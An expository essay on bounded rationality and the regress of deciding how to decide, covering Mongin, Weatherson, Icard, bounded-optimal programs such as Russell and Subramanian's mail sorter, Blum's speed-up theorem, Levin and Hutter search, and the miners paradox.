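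Mongin tests optimisation with a model of a firm, which simplifies a more abstract framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. (They also discussed the harder case in which a higher level replaces optimisation with another method, such as satisficing.) Suppose the firm should make 120 units when wages are low and 80 when wages are high. If rules cost nothing to run, the best one is "Make 120 if wages are low and 80 if they are high". But Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to run if it can lead to more different decisions. The firm should therefore switch to "Always make 120" when wages are low, because that rule gives the same output at a lower cost, and to "Always make 80" when wages are high.

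But "Use one rule if wages are low and the other if they are high" is itself a rule with two possible results. At the next level a simpler rule replaces it in the same way, and this never stops. Mongin concludes that the levels never agree, unless the same output is best at every wage. (The proof also seems to need rules that lead to equally many decisions to cost the same. If "Always make 80" were expensive enough, the firm would use "Always make 120" at both wages, and the replacements could end there.)

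The result is less damaging than it sounds, because if equally varied rules do cost the same, the firm makes 120 units at low wages on every level, and only its rule for arriving at 120 changes. The rule keeps changing because the cost of thinking at each level is counted only at the next level. To prefer "Always make 120" when wages are low, the firm has to know that wages are low and that 120 is then best, which is what the original rule was meant to work out. Halpern and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when their best machine was one that simply prints the right answer.

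With other costs, the output can also change from one level to the next. For example, if the firm pays its programmers the same wage as its other workers, including their pay may change how much it should produce. Mongin acknowledges that his conclusions depend on such assumptions. The regress would be quite different if the wage did not affect the cost of thinking at every level.

Mongin calls a principle reflectively coherent if its advice stays the same when an agent also applies it to its own use of the principle. He argues, without claiming a theorem, that it is sometimes irrational to optimise because optimisation can fail this test. He answers the objection that every principle leads to a similar regress with a counterexample, a routine of optimising up to some level and then always keeping the rule from the level below. A firm could easily follow this routine, and its levels agree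 by design. But they would also agree if the firm had picked its last rule by tossing a coin, so coherence alone doesn't show that the firm has chosen well. Mongin grants that such routines may be grossly inefficient.

### How many levels can pay

A simple calculation limits how many levels of thought can be worthwhile. Suppose each level costs at least *c*, and all the thinking together can't improve the outcome by more than *G*. A strategy that always goes through *k* levels costs at least *kc*, so it is worse than acting at once if *k* is greater than *G*/*c*.

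The baker loses £34 on average by baking last week's number and could at best lose nothing, so *G* is £34. If every level costs at least £2, at most 17 levels can pay for themselves.

Many strategies stop or continue depending on what the agent finds. For these, the limit applies to the average number of levels, because a strategy that averages *K* levels costs at least *Kc* on average. A single run may exceed the limit, as in Hay and colleagues' example of repeated simulations.

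The limit disappears if levels can keep getting cheaper. If they cost £1, 50p, 25p and so on, infinitely many of them cost only £2 in total. Mongin uses a series like this to answer the objection that people can't get through infinitely many stages of reasoning. Such a series seems a poor description of people or machines, which need some minimum time for each step. Lipman accepts that such a minimum, together with a deadline, limits the number of steps.

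The baker can know the limit and still not know where to stop. At most 17 levels can be worth their cost whether looking at the receipts costs £2.50 or £4, but the baker should look only if it costs £2.50, because looking is worth £3.12. Working out that value requires more thinking about how to think. Stopping at the first level that doesn't seem worth its cost isn't safe either, because two computations that are worthless separately can be useful together. The limit also doesn't guarantee that a best strategy exists, since there may be infinitely many ways to think even at a single level.

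### Doing the right thing without working it out

The baker's trouble arises only if an agent has to solve a problem before it can act as the solution requires. Weatherson denies that it has to. On his view, an agent is rational if it follows the procedure that is in fact the best solution to F(P). It doesn't have to work out that the procedure is best, or follow it for that reason.

His example is a shopper called David, who takes any can of chickpeas within reach that isn't obviously damaged. One of the cans is probably slightly better than the others, but finding out which would take more effort than the difference is worth. When he buys eggs, he opens the carton to look for cracks, because that is easy to do and cracked eggs are a waste of money. David never compares the effort with the benefit, but it is enough that his habits match what the comparison would recommend, and that they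 don't do so by accident.

David doesn't need to solve F(P), so he doesn't need to decide how to solve it, and the regress never starts. Weatherson gives three reasons to allow this. Someone designing a robot with limited computing power would give it good rules, but not necessarily the ability to justify them. Knight's berry-picking boy can choose rationally without drawing curves or calculating utilities, as long as his rules reliably lead him to the choices he would have reached by calculating. And anyone who follows rules must follow some of them without consulting a further rule, or they could never begin.

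Weatherson still has to explain why F(P) is the right place to stop. He argues that decision theory already allows for people's limited information. The best dinner to choose is the one that will in fact turn out best, but people lack the information to identify it, so the standard rule is to maximise expected utility instead. People also lack computing power, and he thinks any reason to allow for limited information is also a reason to allow for limited computing power.

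He develops the parallel with economists from Mars, building on a thought experiment of Conlisk's. In the Martians' models, everyone knows every observable fact, including future ones, but can't always work out what follows from them. Let O be the problem of doing what is in fact best, and I the operation of allowing for limited information. Human economists start with I(O), which is P, and argue about whether to move on to F(I(O)). The Martians start with F(O) and argue about whether to move on to I(F(O)).

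A conservative Martian might object that people also lack information about the problem I(F(O)), so economists would need I(I(F(O))), and so on forever. Human economists would reply that people should maximise expected utility according to the beliefs and values they actually have, even if they aren't sure what those are. Weatherson thinks the same reply works for the cost of thinking. If the order in which we add the two limits doesn't matter, humans and Martians should both end up at F(P).

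The parallel does show that a standard can allow for a limit once without having to do so repeatedly. How much this achieves depends on what F(P) includes. If the baker's F(P) covers only how long to calculate, stopping there is as arbitrary as it was in Conlisk's advice and can waste the same £2. If it covers every procedure the baker could follow, including looking at the receipts first, F²(P) adds nothing. Weatherson seems to mean the second, since he describes the aim as getting the best outcome we can, given our limitations. F(P) then resembles Lipman's complete problem, and it too may have no best solution.

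Weatherson's case for allowing for ignorance also raises a difficulty for his answer. He points out that the wise choice is sometimes one that the agent knows is not the best. Suppose the baker has three forecasting methods to choose from. One of the first two will earn £10 and the other nothing, but the baker can't tell which is which. The third will earn £9, so it is the sensible choice, though it is certainly not the best. If the solution to F(P) is the method that would earn the most, the baker could choose it only by luck, and Weatherson rejects standards of that kind when the agent is ignorant of ordinary facts. If the solution depends on the baker's estimates, it is the third method. But then the standard is only as good as those estimates, and improving them takes more thought.

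### Other ways to stop

Icard describes a mechanism that could end the regress, a monitor that chooses between thinking and acting whenever a decision comes up and again after each bout of thought. It works like a reflex, using a few simple cues such as how much is at stake, so the agent doesn't deliberate about the monitor and can ignore its cost. The agent may think about how to think, and about how to do that, up to any level, because the monitor can interrupt at every level. This explains how deliberation can end but not whether it leads to good decisions, and Icard left testing such agents to future work.

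The philosopher Hanti Lin holds that an agent may rationally stop thinking about how to decide once further thought is no longer obviously better than one of the acts available. This standard is easier to apply than Weatherson's, because the baker only has to notice whether there is an obvious reason to go on. A baker who can't tell whether the receipts are worth £3 of effort may ignore them, even if the best procedure includes looking at them. However, fewer things are obvious to someone who seldom reflects, so a careless baker could meet the condition more easily than a careful one.

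Conlisk found only three papers that discuss the regress in any detail. One is Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991). Weatherson would say that David faces no regress problem, because David doesn't have to decide how to decide. Lin thinks there is a problem, because someone who stops deliberating needs a justification for stopping.

Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two general strategies: weakening the norms of rationality and judging behaviour by the deliberation that produced it. The second seems to bring the regress back, because we can then ask whether the agent was rational to deliberate that way.

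### Quick rules and slow justifications

If agents stop the regress by relying on quick rules, someone may still want to know whether the rules are any good, and finding out is usually slow. Suppose David makes 200 small choices a day and needs ten minutes to justify each one. He would need more than 33 hours to justify a single day's choices. He could use a quicker method of checking, but then he would have to check that method too.

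David could instead justify a rule once and use it many times. Weatherson quotes the economist Miles Kimball's suggestion that a shopper might, once in a long while, spend an afternoon working out how carefully to compare products. If four hours' work produced a rule that saved David five minutes a week, he would recover the time in 48 weeks. But he would have to guess how much time the rule would save before spending the afternoon on it, and the shop might rearrange its shelves in the meantime.

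Weatherson thinks David shouldn't spend a Saturday afternoon working out how to decide what to buy. In his view, David is rational if he already shops as he would after working it out. This ends the regress, because David no longer has to justify anything. But it also leaves him unable to tell his good habits from bad ones that feel just as natural.

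## Choosing the best program, and cases where no best program exists

Weatherson judges David by his shopping habits, not by how he chooses each can of chickpeas. In a more exact version of this idea, computer scientists rank whole programs by how well an agent does when it runs them. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better in the same environment.

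Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), put this into symbols. *M* is a machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run. Running a program *l* on *M* in an environment *E* produces a history, which includes everything the agent does and when it does it. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of that history. If the agent could face any of the environments *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, which make up the set **E**, the value of a program is an average, weighted by the probability *p* of each environment:

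$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = p(E_1)\,V(l, M, E_1) + \dots + p(E_n)\,V(l, M, E_n)$$

A bounded-optimal program, written $l_{\text{opt}}$, is one that no other program on the machine beats:

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}_M$$

There is no separate charge for thinking. A slow program acts late, so any loss from the delay is already part of the history.

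### Why programs and not single acts

Russell and Subramanian compare this standard with two others. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given what it has perceived. Except in trivial environments, no program can do this, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules.

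The other standard is to carry out the best series of computations before each decision. An agent aims for this when it weighs the value of each computation against its cost. But choosing the computations also takes time, so an agent may not be able to meet this standard either.

All of a machine's acts and computations come from its program, which is the part that a designer controls. If the designer chooses only among programs that the machine can run, the machine can carry out the best one. Russell and Subramanian compare judging programs instead of single acts to the shift in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules, though they note that philosophers made that shift for other reasons.

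### The mail sorter

The main example is a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several neural networks for reading the codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can run several of them in turn. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer from the best network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

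Suppose there are three networks. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. The time available is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, and a rejected letter is worth nothing. If the machine runs all three in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds, the second after 7, and the third would finish after 14, which is always too late. Time runs out between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so this program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

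The same calculation gives the value of the other programs, and of all of them on a machine that is twice as fast.

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| First network only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Second network only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Third network only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| First, then second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| First, second, then third | 0.25 | 0.435 |

Three of these programs tie for best on the original machine, so a bounded-optimal program need not be unique.

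Running several networks can help only when the time available is uncertain. If the deadline is known, Russell and Subramanian prove that the machine should run only the best network that can finish in time. If each second instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the machine should run only the network whose quality minus the total loss from its running time is highest.

They also simulated a larger sorter with 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds each. Even if the networks always run in order of increasing quality, there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion. Their algorithm finds the best one by filling in a table. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the networks' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of networks, which is on the order of a million here.

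The simulated sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew when arrival times varied more. The networks' accuracy came from an assumed formula, so the 7% is not a measurement from a real sorting office, but it shows that a machine can gain from a better program alone.

### A lucky guess can beat the best program

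Christopher King gives an example in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* (2025). Someone draws a random string of 512 bits and puts it through SHA-3, a standard function that scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. The agent sees only the output and has to guess how many times "e" appears in the original string when written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to f.

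A string of 512 bits has 128 hexadecimal digits, and on average one in sixteen is an "e", so 8 is a sensible guess. (King's essay gives 32, which is the number of bits divided by 16.) For the string in the essay, the right answer is 10.

A program that always guesses 8 is right about 14% of the time, while one that always guesses 10 is right about 10% of the time. In this one case, the program that guesses 10 does better, although it is worse overall. A program could improve on both by storing the right answers for particular outputs, but a terabyte of memory has room for only about 16 billion of the more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible 512-bit strings. Even a program that stores as many answers as it can will almost certainly have to guess.

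King leaves it to the reader to prove formally that guessing the average is close to the best policy. A comment under the essay adds that SHA-3 can turn different strings into the same output, so a one-to-one function would make a cleaner example. The point holds for any question whose answer is fixed by what the agent sees but is too hard to work out, whether or not it involves SHA-3.

For an agent with unlimited computing power, the best policy is to take the best action in every situation, as the Bellman equation of planning theory states. A bounded agent may have no program that does this. We can still call a single action, such as a guess, reasonable if the best program would take it, but we have to evaluate the program first. King therefore goes a little too far in concluding that we can call a whole policy boundedly rational but never a single action.

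### What the verdict depends on

The ranking of programs depends on the machine. The third network alone is worth less than the second on the original mail sorter, but on the faster one it is worth more, and no other program beats it. A program that works well on a fast machine may therefore be a poor choice for a slower one.

Which program is best also depends on which environments count. If the only environment is the one in which the agent sees the particular output in King's essay, the best program just prints "10". Similarly, the best program for factoring only 82,717 just prints "181 and 457". Halpern and colleagues describe one way to exclude such programs, which is to assume that the agent chooses its machine before it knows which number it will face. The agent then needs a program that does well over a range of numbers, but the definition of bounded optimality doesn't determine how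 wide that range should be. Similarly, a habit may be the best one for David's usual shop but a poor one for shops in general, and he can describe the same purchase as one at his usual shop or as one at a shop.

The best program also depends on how likely each environment is. Suppose the original mail sorter has three seconds for each letter on busy days and eight seconds on quiet days, and cannot tell which kind of day it is. Running the third network alone is worth 0 on busy days and 0.7 on quiet ones. Running the first and then the second is worth 0.2 on busy days and 0.5 on quiet ones. The two programs are equally good if half the days are busy, the sequence is better if more are, and the single network is better if fewer are.

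Finally, in Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer supplies the utilities and probabilities. They treat the utility function as external to the agent, which need not represent it. A postal company that cares mostly about speed and a customer who cares mostly about accuracy could therefore disagree about which program is best without either being wrong.

The designer can get close to the best program with imperfect networks and approximate estimates of their quality. Suppose each trained network is at most 0.01 worse than the best possible network of the same speed, and each estimate of a network's quality is off by at most 0.01. Then, by Russell and Subramanian's theorem, the program built from these networks is at most 0.03 worse than the best one. However, the theorem assumes that the designer knows the running times and the probabilities of the deadlines.

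### Icard's case that this is still decision theory

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives a more general account, which also covers people and other animals. For a program π, U(π) is how well an agent does by running it, and C(π) is the cost of the resources it uses, such as time, memory or energy. The overall value is

$$\mathcal{V}(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

The higher this value is, the more resource rational the program is. If differences in cost are small or hard to measure, a theorist can instead exclude programs that use too many resources and rank the rest by U alone.

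Icard adds programs and their costs to the usual ingredients of decision theory (states, probabilities, utilities and expectations). He therefore sees some merit in the charge that his account departs only moderately from the traditional one, which he says some people will consider a strength and others a weakness. The account even accommodates satisficing, because a program that stops at the first result above a certain standard can be one of the best if the utility function treats all such results as equally good.

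Icard also partly answers the worry that theorists could make any behaviour rational by choosing costs freely. Theorists usually measure something definite, such as running time, and convert it to utility at the same rate for every program, so they can't adjust each program's cost separately.

He also describes a case in which the best program's behavior looks unreasonable. An agent with only three memory states receives a series of signals for and against a claim and eventually has to act on it. According to a 2014 analysis by the economist Andrea Wilson, if the series is likely to be long, the best program ignores all but the strongest signal on each side. Once such a signal has moved the agent to one side, the agent rarely leaves it. Two agents who run this program on the same signals in a different order may therefore reach opposite conclusions. With unlimited memory, they could take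 every signal into account, and the order would not matter.

One could object that this advice helps a designer but not an agent. The engineer can take a week to compare sequences of networks before installing one, but the sorter itself gets no guidance on what to do. Similarly, telling a person to run the program with the highest value doesn't identify that program.

Icard largely accepts this. He assesses agents from outside, and does not require them to consider the equation or try to maximise anything. Sometimes the best program involves no deliberation at all. He uses the same point to answer the regress problem, much as Weatherson does. He adds that people can use the equation to assess habits of mind they might want to develop, but grants that this may be "of some limited use" to someone who is deliberating.

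People can be their own designers to some extent, but the regress then returns, because the value of a habit does not include the time spent choosing it. Icard's account is still a form of decision theory because it applies the same standard to every agent, but it does not give every agent a way to choose. Whether a standard binds an agent that cannot apply it is a separate question.

### When every program can be improved

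A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Russell and Subramanian's example is a tournament chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, so the number of different programs the computer can hold is 2 to the power 2²⁶, a finite number with about 20 million digits.

If program length is unlimited, there may be no best program. Suppose an agent faces question number *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ and earns 1 for a correct answer. It never has time to work out an answer, so it can give only the answers stored in its program. A program that stores the first ten answers is worth 0.9990, one that stores the first eleven is worth 0.9995, and each further answer adds more value. But if 0.01 is deducted for each stored answer, a best program exists. It stores the first six answers and is worth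 about 0.924.

In this example, the programs soon become almost equally good. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there are problems for which each program is far slower than some other. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, states a version of Blum's speed-up theorem about a predicate, which is a question with a yes-or-no answer for every input *x*. There is a predicate *P* such that, for any program *p* that answers it correctly, another program *q* also answers it correctly and is exponentially faster. If *t*ₚ(*x*) and *t*_q(*x*) are their running times, then for some constant *C*

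$$t_q(x) \le C \log t_p(x) \quad \text{for all but finitely many inputs } x$$

For example, if *p* takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some long input, *q* takes about 1,000 × *C* steps. A third program is exponentially faster than *q*, and so on forever. One can replace the logarithm with any computable function that grows without limit, however slowly, so the improvements can be as large as one likes.

The sequence of faster programs can continue forever because no single input benefits from every improvement. Each new program may be no faster on some inputs, and later programs are faster only on longer and longer inputs. On any particular input, the improvements must eventually stop, because no program can finish in less than one step. Taking logarithms (to base 2) repeatedly reduces even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to 1,000, then to about 10, 3.3, 1.7 and 0.8.

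The usual proof constructs *P* so that every fast program gets some input wrong. It goes through a list of all programs and gives each one a time limit for each input. If a program answers an input within its limit, the proof gives *P* the opposite answer on that input and crosses the program off. The programs near the top of the list have by far the highest limits, so checking them takes most of the time needed to compute *P*.

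Someone who knew which of the first hundred programs the proof ever crosses off, and at which inputs, could write these facts into a program for *P*. That program would no longer have to check the first hundred and would be much faster on long inputs. Someone who knew the same about the first thousand could write a still faster program. Each of these programs exists, but there is no general way to work out the facts that go into them.

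Blum's predicate is artificial. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), many people think that no natural problem has this kind of speed-up. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) reports no unconditional result of this kind for a natural class of problems on a general model of computation. In one technical sense, almost all computable predicates have this kind of speed-up, but that doesn't show that an agent is likely to encounter such a predicate.

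The theorem also doesn't imply that a real agent has no best program. If its machine can hold only finitely many programs, one of them is the best. If the agent will face only finitely many inputs, some program has the lowest total running time on them, because running times are whole numbers and can't decrease forever. Even an agent that could face infinitely many inputs may gain nothing from a speed-up. Suppose the sped-up program is slower than the original on every input with fewer than a trillion digits, and the agent almost never gets a longer one. Then the original may well have the higher expected utility.

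### A best program that no general method can identify

Sometimes a best program exists but there is no general way to find it. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a computer program will ever halt. If it bets that the program will halt, it wins £1 when the program does. If it bets that the program will run forever, it gets £1 now but has to return it if the program halts. If we ignore how long the agent waits for its money, one of the two simple programs "bet on halting" and "bet on running forever" is a best program for this environment.

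A method that always identified the best program would therefore determine, for any program, whether it ever halts. No method can do this. If one could, we could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then halts if and only if the method predicts that it will run forever, so the method would be wrong about that program.

Someone may still be able to get any particular bet right. People can often prove that a certain program halts or that it doesn't, but no single method works for all programs.

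There is also no method that can decide, for every program, whether it computes a given function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Levin derives in the same notes. Someone searching for the fastest correct program therefore can't always tell which candidates are correct. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, mentions the related limit that no method can always determine whether a program is the shortest one that computes its function.

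Icard describes how both difficulties arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in 1996 that there is a program for playing this game to which no program is a best reply. It punishes defections after a delay, in a pattern so complicated that replying perfectly would require solving the halting problem. Later rounds count for less, so a program can come as close as one likes to a perfect reply by storing the right moves for more of the early rounds, but there is always a better program.

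They also found groups of opponents in which each opponent has a program that is a best reply to it, but no single program can find that reply from a description of the opponent.

For the chess computer, the problem is instead that finding the best program is impossible in practice. If we specify exactly how its opponents play, we could in principle try every program and compare the results, but the number of programs has 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one.

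### Programs that are nearly the best

Since the best program is so hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property. Let *kM* be a machine that is *k* times as fast as *M*, and let *V*\* be a program's value in the worst environment of complexity *n*. A program *l* has asymptotic bounded optimality if there are numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

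$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

In other words, once environments are complex enough, *l* can match the worst-case performance of any other program if it runs on a machine *k* times as fast. The same *k* must work for every other program.

They use this property to deal with agents that don't know how much time they have. Their method is to take the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on, and run them one after another. If some rival finishes its work after *t* seconds, the first deadline in the series that is long enough is less than 2*t*. All the deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than 4*t*, so a machine four times as fast gets through them within *t* seconds. (If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the machine has to be faster still.)

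None of the three networks finishes within one second. The first is best for deadlines of two or four seconds, and the third is best for eight. The combined program therefore runs the first network twice and then the third. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, it does at least as well as running the first network and then the second on the original machine.

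Most of this advantage comes from the faster machine. When the time available is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, the combined program is worth about 0.55 on the fast machine, but running the third network alone there is worth about 0.58. On the original machine, the combined program wouldn't finish the third network until 11 seconds had passed, so it is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. An agent that can't get a faster machine may do much better with a program made for its actual deadlines.

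The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a signal at the deadline, the program can stop then. If each second of delay lowers utility instead, Russell and Subramanian give the program a target quality and let it stop when it reaches the target. This is a form of satisficing, but they base the target on the quality a good program would achieve under that particular time penalty, so the designer has to find that quality first.

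### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of 82,717. The method, now called universal search or Levin search, runs all programs in parallel, checks whatever they output, and stops at the first correct answer. A program *l* bits long gets 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so if it finds the answer, universal search takes at most 2ˡ times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

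Hutter describes a simpler version that numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 3 every eighth. If program 3 needs 100 steps to find and check an answer, the search takes at most 804 steps, even if nobody knows beforehand that program 3 is the good one.

For each program, this factor is the same however long the input is. Universal search is therefore as fast as the best program "up to a constant factor", which is how computer scientists usually compare programs. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because there is no similarly quick way to check answers to Blum's predicate.

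But the constant can be enormous. If the good program is number 100 on the list, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If that program could find an answer in a millionth of a second, universal search might take 10²⁴ seconds, which is millions of times the age of the universe. Hutter notes that researchers have still used Levin search successfully on some difficult machine learning problems by applying it carefully.

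### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter found a way to avoid the large multiplying factor, which also works for many problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm starts with a program known to be correct, or an exact specification of the problem, and searches through proofs as well as programs. It uses a tenth of its time to list all possible proofs in some formal system, looking for any that show that a program *p* gives the same outputs as the original and never takes longer than some time limit *t*ₚ(*x*). It uses another tenth to calculate these limits for the given input. In the remaining time, it runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then from the beginning for two steps, then four, and so on until a program finishes.

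For any program *p* whose correctness and time limit have a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here *time* with the subscript *t*ₚ is the time needed to calculate the limit itself, and *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ are constants that depend on *p* but not on the input. The 5 arises in much the same way as Russell and Subramanian's 4. The repeated runs add up to less than four times the length needed, but they use only 80% of the computing time, which raises the factor from 4 to 5.

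The algorithm avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs with such proofs. Blum's faster and faster programs contain facts about which other programs his proof crosses off, and many of these facts may not be provable in the system.

Hutter illustrates the result with multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about 2*n*³ steps. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only about *n*² log *n*. If one does and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower than it on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the faster method.

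The difficulty is how large the tables must be. The constant *c*ₚ is 40 × 2^(*L*+1), times a factor that grows with the square of *L*, where *L* is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, would be remarkably short, but 40 × 2¹⁰⁰¹ alone is nearly 10³⁰³. The ordinary method takes fewer steps than that until the tables have about 8 × 10¹⁰⁰ rows. By comparison, Levin estimates that the visible universe contains fewer than 2³⁰⁶ atoms, or about 10⁹².

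On any table that could exist, then, Hutter's algorithm would in effect run the ordinary method, taking up to five times as long as running it directly. Hutter points out that the algorithm can save its progress through the proofs from one input to the next, so it incurs *c*ₚ only once, but 10³⁰³ steps are too many to run even once. He calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and says the paper could serve as a warning about notation that hides them. Better theorem provers might reduce the constants.

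If the proof system that Hutter's algorithm uses is consistent, it cannot prove the algorithm correct. Such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The algorithm would therefore leave itself out of its search. Hutter's argument that the algorithm works is still sound, but it has to be made from outside the system.

Hutter ends by asking whether searching for programs that are fastest on very large inputs will usually produce programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His own algorithm and Levin search suggest it will, though he says this may only be because nobody has found better algorithms yet.

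## What an agent ought to do when it cannot tell which method is best

A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has a best program, but nobody knows which one it is. People are often in a similar position when they choose how to make a decision. It isn't obvious what they ought to do, because three plausible claims conflict:

- An agent ought to follow the best deliberation strategy that it could run.
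- An agent ought to do only what it can knowingly do.
- The agent cannot identify the best strategy.

If the agent ought to follow the best strategy, and ought to do only what it can knowingly do, then it must be able to follow the best strategy knowingly, which requires identifying it. If the agent can't identify it, at least one of those two claims is false. We could require less than the best strategy, allow that agents ought to do some things they can't knowingly do, or argue that the agent can identify the best strategy after all.

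### A safe with an unknown combination

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. She can dial those ten digits as easily as any others, so there is something she could decide to do that would open the safe. Schwarz calls this weaker sense of being able to open it "effective" ability. Maisy lacks "transparent" ability, which also requires her to know what to do. She could try all ten billion combinations, but at one per second that would take about 317 years.

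Schwarz has to qualify this, because people can sometimes do things they believe are impossible. Dotty is in a room whose only door is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked. She can surely leave, although she doesn't know that deciding to leave would get her out. Schwarz therefore requires only that she would know what to do if she assumed she could leave. Now suppose there are three doors, only one is unlocked, and it will lock if she tries a wrong one. Even if Dotty assumes she can leave, she doesn't know which door to try, so she can leave only by luck.

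Suppose opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. Schwarz denies that Maisy ought to open it, because judgements about what someone ought to do serve as advice, and advice is pointless if the person has no idea how to follow it. "Dial 448-961-5237" is good advice from somebody who knows the combination, but "Open the safe" is useless. Schwarz finds it counterintuitive to say that Maisy ought to open the safe but shouldn't be blamed for failing, and he thinks this view ignores the advisory role of "ought".

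Howard-Snyder, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), uses a similar argument against the view that people ought always to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She can't beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although there is a series of moves that would beat him and she can make each of them. Similarly, she argues, people can't produce the best consequences, so it is false that they ought to. Erik Carlson, from whom Schwarz borrowed the safe, raised two objections. He doubted that people are typically unable to produce the best consequences, and he added that even if they are unable to in some sense, the view does not tell them to produce the best consequences in that sense. Andrić (2016) examines the dispute.

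An agent looking for the best strategy is like Maisy. If the best strategy is the third on its list, the agent can knowingly run the third strategy, but it can't know that this is the best one. An adviser who had all the facts could tell it to run the third, and the agent could follow that advice. The three claims therefore conflict for an agent that has to advise itself, but not for one with such an adviser.

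### Ten miners and three programs

*The miners paradox* reproduces a case from a 2010 article by the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You don't know which, and you have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten survive, and if you block the other, all ten die. If you block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and kills only the miner lowest down. In Shaffer's version, the two locations are equally likely.

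| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

You should block neither shaft, even though you can be certain that this is not the best act, because blocking the right one would save all ten miners instead of nine. If *p* is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, so it is better than blocking neither only if *p* is above 0.9. A tip about their location that is right 80% of the time should therefore not change what you do. If the tip is right 95% of the time, you should act on it and save 9.5 miners on average.

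The baker with three forecasting methods faced the same kind of choice. For another example, suppose an agent has ten problems to solve and time to run only one program on them. The problems are all of kind A or all of kind B, with equal probability. Program A solves every problem of kind A and none of kind B, program B does the reverse, and a general program solves nine out of ten of either kind. The general program is never the best one for the batch, but it has the highest expected utility. If the agent gets many batches and the kind varies unpredictably, it will solve nine problems per batch with the general program, but only about five on average by guessing between A and B.

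The answer changes if the agent can learn. Suppose every batch is of the same kind, and the agent sees the results of each batch before starting the next. It can run program A on the first batch and switch to B if that fails. It then solves, on average, five problems in the first batch and ten in each later one. Over *n* batches it solves an average of 10*n* − 5 problems, compared with 9*n* for the general program, so experimenting is better if there are more than five batches.

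"The best strategy" can therefore mean the strategy that will in fact do best or the one with the highest expected utility on the agent's information. An agent can reasonably aim for the highest expected utility. Insisting on the strategy that will in fact do best would be a mistake, like telling someone to save all ten miners. Here the agent can tell which strategy has the highest expected utility, so on this reading the claim that it cannot identify the best strategy is false.

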